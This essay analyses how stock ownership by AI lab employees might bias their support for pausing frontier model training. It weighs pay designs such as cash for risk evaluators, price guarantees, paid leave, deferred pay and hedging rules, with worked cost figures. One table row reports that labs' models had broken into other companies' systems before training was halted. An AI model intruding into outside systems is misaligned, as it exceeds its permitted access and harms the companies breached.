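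Anthropic's outside investors held stock without sharing the company's culture, and some reacted differently from its staff. Axios, citing The Information, reported in August that certain investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, while another thought the warnings were credible. This suggests an owner's reaction to such warnings depends a good deal on who the owner is. It can't show how much more loudly Anthropic's staff might have called for a halt if they had owned no equity.

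### Surveys of lab staff

An anonymous survey could answer some of these questions better than a public letter, because employees could respond without worrying about pleasing a boss or protecting a career. No published survey seems to have asked employees of the leading labs whether they want a pause. The large surveys cover AI researchers in general. In the one AI Impacts ran in 2022, the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, but most of those polled didn't work at these labs.

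*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests asking lab employees whether they would publicly sign some version of a conditional pledge to stop work. If the pledge took effect only once enough people at every major lab had signed, employees could support a stoppage without fearing that rivals would carry on. They would still risk their jobs and unvested stock when the stoppage began, so signing the pledge would mean considerably more than signing "Pacing the Frontier".

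To test the effect of equity, a survey would have to ask separately about a pause by the respondent's own company and a pause by all labs, and record roughly how much stock each person held and had sold. If employees with large unsold holdings opposed a pause by their own company much more than colleagues with similar views on AI risk who had already sold, stock would be a likely reason. Until someone runs such a survey, the public record fits several explanations.

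| View of staff equity | Expected behavior | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees put their wealth first | Staff with the most to lose ask for a slowdown least often | Anthropic had the highest signing rate, although signing cost almost nothing. The 2023 revolt protected a share sale, but staff had other reasons for it |
| Stock biases judgment about one's own company | Staff admit that AI is dangerous but don't press their own employer to stop alone | Most public calls were for coordination. People who sincerely think stopping alone is useless would have done the same |
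| Stock makes warnings more credible, and cash makes it easier to leave | Wealthy staff speak up or resign, and companies listen | Senior staff spoke up and several left. Both labs halted some training, but only after their models had broken into other companies' systems |
| Hiring and leadership matter more than stock | Signing rates follow the views of each company's leaders | Anthropic's chief executive signed and Meta's attacked talk of doom, and their staff's signing rates differed in the same direction |

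## Pay designs that would leave staff indifferent to a pause

If stock makes employees reluctant to back a pause, their company could change how it pays them. The goal would be financial indifference, meaning that an employee's total wealth, including unvested grants, would be the same whether or not the company pauses. Employees would still have views about a pause, based on the danger, their work and their colleagues, but they would have no financial reason to prefer either outcome.

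### What indifference requires

To make an employee indifferent, the company has to pay them exactly what a pause would cost them:

payment = d × V + [q − q′ × (1 − d)] × U

Here V is the value of the employee's vested shares and U the value of their unvested ones, both at the price before the pause. The share price falls by the fraction d. The employee's chance of staying long enough to earn the unvested shares is q without a pause and q′ with one.

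Suppose an employee has $10 million in vested shares and $6 million in unvested shares, and a one-year pause by their company alone would cut the share price by 44 percent. If they were sure to keep their job whether or not the company paused, a payment of about $7 million would leave them indifferent to the pause. If they would lose their job because of the pause, the payment would have to be $10.4 million, because they would lose all their unvested stock.

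The table shows what happens if the company pays too little or too much, assuming the employee is a risk evaluator who keeps their job and whose finding has a 30 percent chance of stopping the company.

| Part of the loss covered | Change in wealth if the company pauses | Average gain or loss from reporting the finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | −$7.0 million | −$2.1 million |
| 80% | −$1.4 million | −$420,000 |
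| 100% | $0 | $0 |
| 120% | +$1.4 million | +$420,000 |

At 80 percent, a fifth of the original pressure to stay quiet remains. At 120 percent, an evaluator with weak evidence gains $420,000 on average by calling the model dangerous, so the company should expect false alarms.

The payment has to depend on how far the share price falls, because a fixed sum agreed in advance would almost never match the employee's loss. If the company's rivals joined the pause, for example, the share price might fall by only 7 percent. This employee would then lose $1.1 million on the stock, and a promised payment of $7 million would leave them $5.9 million ahead.

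Even a payment that tracks the share price can't make everyone indifferent. An employee who expects the shares to double will feel that a pause has cost them far more than the market price shows, and no company could sensibly insure every employee against losses based on their own forecast. The payment also needs to cover shares pledged to charity, or donors will still worry about what their causes would lose.

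### Cash instead of equity

The simplest design is Adam Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash, so that they own nothing that a pause would devalue. One objector estimated that paying a thousand engineers and researchers this way would cost a large lab an extra $600 million a year. Others replied that only a small fraction of staff work on evaluations, and that OpenAI could probably raise that much anyway.

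Such a change might cover the employees who see Anthropic's unredacted Risk Reports, in which the company explains whether it thinks the dangers of its models are justified. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires at least 200 employees to see each report in this form. Not all of them are evaluators, but they are best placed to dispute the findings. Replacing stock with cash at $600,000 each would cost $120 million a year for 200 employees and about $3.2 billion for all 5,300.

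Those totals use 2024 pay levels. At roughly $2 million per person, about what OpenAI's London staff received in shares in 2025, they would be $400 million and $10.6 billion. Anthropic could easily afford the smaller sum, since Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Paying everyone in cash would be a serious expense, though it would reduce dilution for shareholders.

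Paying evaluators in cash doesn't remove their stake in shares they already own. An engineer who moves into evaluation after three years may hold $10 million in shares, which could still lose value in a pause. To remove that stake, the company would have to require a sale before the move, which could put good people off the job. It would also have to define exactly who counts as an evaluator. Participants in the discussion of Scholl's proposal thought companies should do this anyway, but expected it to make moving in and out of the role harder.

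The people who make the final decision would keep their stock too. At Anthropic, staff experts write the Risk Report, but the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the scaling policy, decide whether its assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Paying 200 evaluators in cash would leave Amodei with about $20 billion in shares. The evaluators would also lose the credibility that comes from sharing their colleagues' losses.

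Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. That would exclude anyone without other income, and evaluators short of money would be easier to pressure. It also fails in the most important case. If a company stops a model because of a warning, nobody may ever find out whether the model would have caused a disaster.

### Buying staff out before a pause

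A company could buy back the stock its employees already hold, as one supporter of paying staff in cash suggested. Employees would then have cash, which a pause wouldn't devalue, and the company would bear any loss on the shares. For example, a share it bought for $83 would be worth about $46 after a 44 percent fall.

Such a buyout has to happen well before anyone expects a pause. If managers suspected that they would stop training next month, buying shares from staff at full price would enrich insiders at other shareholders' expense and risk lawsuits. Attentive investors would also infer from the purchase that something was wrong.

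Once a company is listed, routine sales to the public can serve the same purpose at no cost to the company. Before its listing, Anthropic considered making rank-and-file employees sell only through 10b5-1 plans, which sell shares on a schedule the employee sets in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. Usually only top executives and some finance and legal staff use these plans. Anthropic was reportedly concerned about insider trading rather than bias about a pause.

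The plans would still suit risk evaluators. An evaluator who adopts one before learning anything confidential can keep selling while a worrying test is under way. If the plan sells an eighth of a $10 million holding every three months, half is sold after a year, and the loss from a 44 percent fall in the share price drops from $4.4 million to $2.2 million. But requiring employees to sell only through a plan doesn't make them sell, and someone who expects the price to rise could schedule very small sales or none.

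New grants also keep rebuilding the stake. Suppose an employee receives $2 million in stock every year, each grant vests in equal parts over four years, and they sell every share as soon as it vests. Just after each new grant, they would have $5 million unvested and would lose $2.2 million of it in the same pause. If each grant vested within a year, they would have at most $2 million unvested and lose $880,000. But faster vesting would give staff less reason to stay, and keeping them is a large part of why the company pays them in stock.

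### What a guaranteed price would cost

A company could keep paying staff in stock but promise to protect its value in a pause. If it declared one, it would either buy employees' shares at the pre-pause price or let them keep the shares and compensate them for any fall in price. Employees would still gain from growth, without losing anything if the company paused.

Guaranteeing Anthropic's staff against a 50 percent fall in the share price would cost about $116 billion, since EconoTimes values their options and restricted stock units at about $232 billion at the listing price. The cost of exercising the options barely changes this, because an option with a $2.91 exercise price loses the same $41.50 as a share in that fall. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private share sale alongside it, so the guarantee would use up almost all of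 that money.

Anthropic could pay that amount and, counting the $131 billion it already had, be left with about $132 billion. That would cover a little under two years of its computing and other commitments at the coming year's rate, compared with three and a half years without the guarantee. Buying the shares outright would be much harder, since it would take $232 billion of the company's $248 billion. Under either plan, some payments would fall due only as awards vested.

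The cost also rises with the share price. Cameron values the same awards at more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price, so covering half would take at least $135 billion. At about $120 a share, the price in early December, covering half would take $168 billion.

Even $116 billion is too low, because paying it would push the share price down further. Suppose a pause halves the company's value from $1,494 billion to $747 billion, and the company tops up 2.8 billion staff shares to $83. If p is the new price of each of its 18 billion shares, then, in billions of dollars:

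18 × p = 747 − 2.8 × (83 − p)

The share price falls to about $34 instead of $41.50, and the payment comes to about $138 billion. Staff lose nothing, but outside shareholders lose 59 percent instead of 50. The founders would also lose more if the guarantee left them out. A founder with 240 million shares would lose about another $1.8 billion, which would make the company's most powerful people less willing to pause.

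A guarantee for evaluators alone avoids most of this. The table leaves out the further fall in price that the payments would cause.

| Who gets the guarantee | Stock covered | Cost of a 7% fall | Cost of a 50% fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All staff | $232 billion | $16 billion | $116 billion |
| All staff, on their first $10 million | Up to $53 billion | Up to $3.7 billion | Up to $26.5 billion |
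| 300 evaluators with the average holding of $44 million | $13.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 300 evaluators with $10 million each | $3 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.5 billion |

Anthropic could cover 300 evaluators for less than 3 percent of its cash, even if they held the average amount. OpenAI could probably afford similar coverage, since $1.5 billion is less than a quarter of what it spent on its August buyback. Covering evaluators who joined early would cost more. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) counts at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more, and covering half of their stock would take at least $20 billion.

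Limiting coverage to each person's first $10 million seems the best compromise for a company that wants to include everyone. It would protect the money people rely on for security and leave only the very rich with much to lose.

The expected cost is far lower than these totals. If the chance of a pause is 2 percent, as a prediction market implied in June, a guarantee for all staff has an expected cost of about $2.8 billion, or 0.2 percent of the company's value. A board that finds this too expensive presumably thinks the chance of a pause is higher than 2 percent.

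But the company would owe the money just when its revenue was most at risk, so employees might reasonably doubt that it would pay. Putting evaluators' money aside in a separate account would solve this for them, but putting aside $138 billion for all staff would leave the company too little for anything else.

A fixed guaranteed price could also give staff a reason to favor a pause. If it stayed at $83 and the shares fell to $50 because a rival released a better model, a pause would be worth $33 a share to staff. Setting the guarantee at the average price over the previous three months would reduce this incentive, though staff could still gain by pausing soon after a crash.

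The company would also have to define a pause. OpenAI's two-week halt in reinforcement learning in 2026 stopped some training while other work continued, so employees and managers could have argued for months over whether it counted. Managers who wanted to avoid paying could call every halt a delay. Anthropic's trustees, who are supposed to own no stock, would be better placed than its executives to decide.

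### Paid leave and other work

Employees can also lose their jobs in a pause, and a company can protect jobs more cheaply than it can protect its share price. One online proposal warns that researchers whose work has stopped might revolt, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, or take their skills to a rival that is still building. A company that expects to lose its best researchers if it pauses has a strong reason never to do so. The proposal recommends giving staff plenty of warning, other projects to work on, or several years of paid time off.

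These measures keep q′ close to q in the indifference formula. For the employee with $6 million unvested, paid leave with continued vesting would cut the loss on that stock from $6 million to $2.6 million. Their vested shares would still lose value.

Putting 1,000 researchers on leave for a year at the full $850,000 that large labs paid in 2024 would cost $850 million, which is small compared with the cost of a guarantee, and only about a third of it would be in cash. Paid leave also has a legal advantage in California, where courts won't enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor after leaving a job. Someone on paid leave is still an employee, so the company can forbid them to work for a rival.

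Several years of leave could be too attractive, though. A tired researcher who would keep their pay and vesting might start to hope for a pause, and would return with out-of-date skills. Reassignment is better because the company gets work in return for the pay.

One participant in the discussion thought a large company would struggle to switch so many people within weeks, and suggested giving every employee a "pause role" in advance, a project or team to join if the company stopped. The same person expected detailed planning to be hard because the right work would depend on what had caused the pause. Another was more optimistic, pointing out that software companies often move people between teams, and that staff who keep servers running or clean data could carry on much as before. That seems right for most of the company, but less so for the relatively few researchers who train new models,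 who are also the people rivals most want to hire.

A company could have some staff work on products based on existing models or on specialized AI, such as tools for predicting the shapes of proteins. This would bring in revenue and limit the fall in the share price. It would also lead to disputes about which specialized systems were safe to keep improving.

### Shares in rival labs

If a lab pauses alone, its rivals gain many of the customers it loses, so employees who owned shares in several labs would lose less. Suppose the value of an employee's own company falls by 44 percent and its rivals rise by 15 percent. An employee with $10 million entirely in their own company would lose $4.4 million. With half of that money in rivals, they would lose $1.45 million, and with about three quarters in rivals, they would break even.

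A pool of shares in several labs would not leave staff indifferent to a coordinated pause. If every lab's shares fell by 7 percent, an employee with $10 million in lab shares would lose $700,000 however the money was divided among the labs. The pool would weaken the incentive to race, because its owners would profit whichever lab won, but it would give them a shared interest in resisting limits on the whole industry. An employee with too much in rivals might even gain from their own company's failure.

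A pool of OpenAI and Anthropic stock would also be hard to set up. OpenAI is still private, and before Anthropic listed, transfers of "any interest in Anthropic stock" were void without its board's approval, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). An official pool would have needed permission from both companies. An Anthropic employee can now build a rough version alone by selling shares as the lock-up ends and buying Alphabet or Microsoft. But those companies' other businesses are so large that a pause at Anthropic would barely raise their share prices.

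### Pay that depends on how AI turns out

A participant in the discussion of Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay only if the company, or the world, produced AI that safely and massively improved life. Suppose an employee has a claim to a fixed $10 million if AI goes well, and a pause would raise the chance of that from 70 to 80 percent. The claim is worth $7 million on average without the pause and $8 million with it. Delaying the payment by a year would probably offset only part of the gain.

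Windfall equity adds nothing if humanity goes extinct, because ordinary shares would be worthless too. It helps with dangers that would leave shareholders rich, such as an extreme concentration of wealth. If the company banned transfers, employees also couldn't cash out early by selling to an investor who ignored the risk.

A claim that pays only if the employee's own lab builds beneficial AI still rewards racing to be first. Making it pay whichever lab succeeds would remove that reward, but shareholders would then be paying staff for a competitor's success.

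Somebody would also have to decide when AI had gone well, perhaps decades from now and after years of disagreement. Employees can't pay rent with such a claim, and many would treat it as nearly worthless when comparing job offers. It could work as a bonus for leaders who are already rich, but it could hardly replace ordinary pay.

### Deferred and debt-like pay

Banks faced a similar problem after the 2008 crisis, because shareholders gained most of the profit from risky lending while creditors and governments bore much of the loss. *Regulating Bankers' Pay* (2010), by Lucian Bebchuk and Holger Spamann, proposed tying executives' pay to a mix of a bank's securities, including bonds, instead of its ordinary shares alone. Executives would then share in losses that shareholders could ignore.

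In *Inside Debt* (2011), Alex Edmans and Qi Liu argued for paying executives partly with debt in their own company, such as pensions that would lose value in a bankruptcy. Unlike a bonus for staying solvent, which depends only on whether the company fails, the value of debt also depends on how much is left afterwards, so executives who hold it have a reason to limit the damage.

An AI lab could promise an employee $10 million in ten years instead of giving them $10 million in shares. A pause that cut the company's value from $1.5 trillion to $750 billion would hardly affect that promise, because the company could still pay. The employee would therefore be nearly indifferent to a pause the company could survive. They would still have a financial reason to prevent disasters, because a ruinous accident could leave the company unable to pay.

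Debt would not make staff indifferent to a pause that threatened the company's survival. Anthropic has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, by Mowshowitz's count, and a long pause by Anthropic alone could leave it unable to pay its suppliers or staff. Employees with deferred pay might therefore support a three-month pause but strongly oppose one lasting three years.

The remedy also fits AI less well than banking. A bank's creditors bear much of the damage when it fails, so the price of its debt reflects the danger. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would never have lent the lab anything, so the price of its debt would not reflect the harm to them. A company that holds back pay for ten years can also use it to threaten critics throughout that time, as OpenAI once did with vested equity. The contract would need to forbid the company from cancelling deferred pay over anything an employee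 said.

### Warning recruits

The cheapest measure is to tell new employees what to expect. One online suggestion was to sit down with each recruit and explain that the company's default plan is to pause AI development at some point, and that their equity "might tank" when it does. People who couldn't accept this might go elsewhere. Those who joined would be less likely to count on the full value of their stock or feel cheated by a pause.

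A believable warning about a pause can cost the company money. A recruit who sees a 20 percent chance of a pause that halves the share price should value a $1 million grant at $900,000, and might ask for a grant about 11 percent larger to compensate. The warning also doesn't reduce the recruit's financial stake in avoiding a pause. People can know for years that they may lose half their wealth and still fight hard to keep it when a pause is proposed. If the company doesn't really plan to pause, the warning is only a formality.

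### What Anthropic has promised and dropped

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "manage our plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. This promise could have covered several of these designs, but it didn't mention staff equity, so Anthropic could have kept it just by holding enough cash.

The promise lasted about a year. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced it with exercises to prepare for a pause and a commitment to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" about the possibility. That commitment comes fairly close to warning staff about their shares, although it doesn't mention money either. Anthropic kept this wording in May 2025, but the July 2026 version has neither promise and says only that the company would "strongly consider" pausing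 in some cases and would delay development in others.

Anthropic's summary of the October 2024 changes mentions revised procedural commitments but not that the company dropped its commitment about finances. Dropping it may have made little practical difference so far, since the company has far more cash than it did in 2023. But Anthropic has also signed computing contracts that would make a long pause much harder to afford, and the commitment should have influenced decisions of that sort.

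Anthropic's conflict-of-interest policy bars outside reviewers if they or their superiors have a financial interest in the company, but it has no such rule for the Anthropic employees who write the report.

The trustees who choose most of Anthropic's directors are the clearest existing example of people who wouldn't lose money from a pause. When Anthropic announced a new trustee, it said that trustees have no financial stake in the company, so their pay can't include its shares. This rule would allow a cash fee, as long as the fee didn't rise with the share price. The existing trustees make appointments for renewable one-year terms, so a trustee who supported a pause wouldn't need management's approval to stay.

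Trustees also have some direct influence over a pause. If Anthropic's case for going ahead with a risky model rests largely on rivals posing similar dangers, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report. Anthropic would probably use that argument in a race, so the trustees' lack of a stake could matter a good deal.

### Rules against hedging

Employees could hedge against a pause by buying an investment that gains value when their company's shares fall. The usual choice is a put option, the right to sell a share at a set price. With a put at $83, an employee whose shares fell to $46 could still sell them for $83.

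Many listed companies forbid staff from hedging their stock, because they pay staff in stock so that staff will lose money when its price falls. US rules require listed companies to disclose their hedging policies for employees and directors, but don't require a ban. Lock-up agreements commonly forbid hedging as well as sales. Anthropic's old rule against transferring "any interest" in its stock could have blocked some hedges too, although the company was mainly warning people about unauthorized sales.

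Ordinary hedges are also expensive. If investors expected Anthropic's share price to swing by about 60 percent a year, a one-year option to sell a share at $83 (a put) would cost roughly $20 when the shares stood at $83. Protecting $10 million in stock this way would cost about $2.4 million, most of which would cover falls unrelated to a pause. If there were a 2 percent chance each year of a pause that halved the price, insuring the same stock against only that risk should cost about $100,000 a year.

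An outside insurer would be wary of selling evaluators insurance against a pause, because they would know much more than the insurer about whether one was coming. An evaluator who bought puts after seeing an alarming test result could also go to prison for insider trading. A company could let evaluators hedge on a fixed schedule and only up to the number of shares they own, since anyone with more puts than shares would profit from bad news.

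### Who would have to agree

Most of these designs need approval from people who own stock themselves.

| Design | Who would have to adopt it | Why they might refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash for evaluators | Executives and the board | Recruits may prefer a rival's stock |
| Early buyouts or preset sales | The board, and staff who choose how much to sell | Staff would miss later gains |
| Guaranteed price | The board | Other shareholders would bear a larger loss |
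| Paid leave and reassignment | Executives | Planning for a pause may alarm investors |
| Pool of rival shares | Several labs' boards | It would give staff a reason to help competitors |
| Windfall equity | The board and an outside judge | Staff would value it at very little |
| Deferred pay | The board or a regulator | Staff want their money sooner |
| Warnings to recruits | Executives and recruiters | Job offers would look worse |
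| Permission to hedge | The board | Staff would share less of shareholders' losses |

At Anthropic, the trust's majority on the board gives people without a stake some influence over these changes. But the founders hold most of the general shareholder vote, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so it doesn't need a fully independent committee to set executives' pay.

Shareholders may have little reason to insist on such pay designs. In *Executive Compensation and Risk Taking* (2015), Patrick Bolton, Hamid Mehran and Joel Shapiro found that tying bank executives' pay partly to the price of the bank's debt could in principle curb excessive risk, but that shareholders might not want such contracts when deposit insurance or inattentive lenders bore part of the cost. An AI lab's shareholders are in a similar position, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would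 fall on other people.

Competition for staff makes it harder for any lab to be the first to change how it pays them. If Anthropic replaced stock with cash for all its researchers, OpenAI could offer them stock that might make them rich. Paying only evaluators in cash carries less of this risk, since there are few of them and the company could pay them generously. The labs can't agree among themselves to stop offering stock, because US competition law forbids employers from fixing pay together.

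A government could impose the same pay rule on every AI lab, so that no lab would lose recruits by adopting it first. The European Union already requires banks to defer at least 40 percent of the bonuses of staff whose decisions create serious risk, usually for four years or more. A similar law for AI could require labs to pay their risk evaluators in cash.
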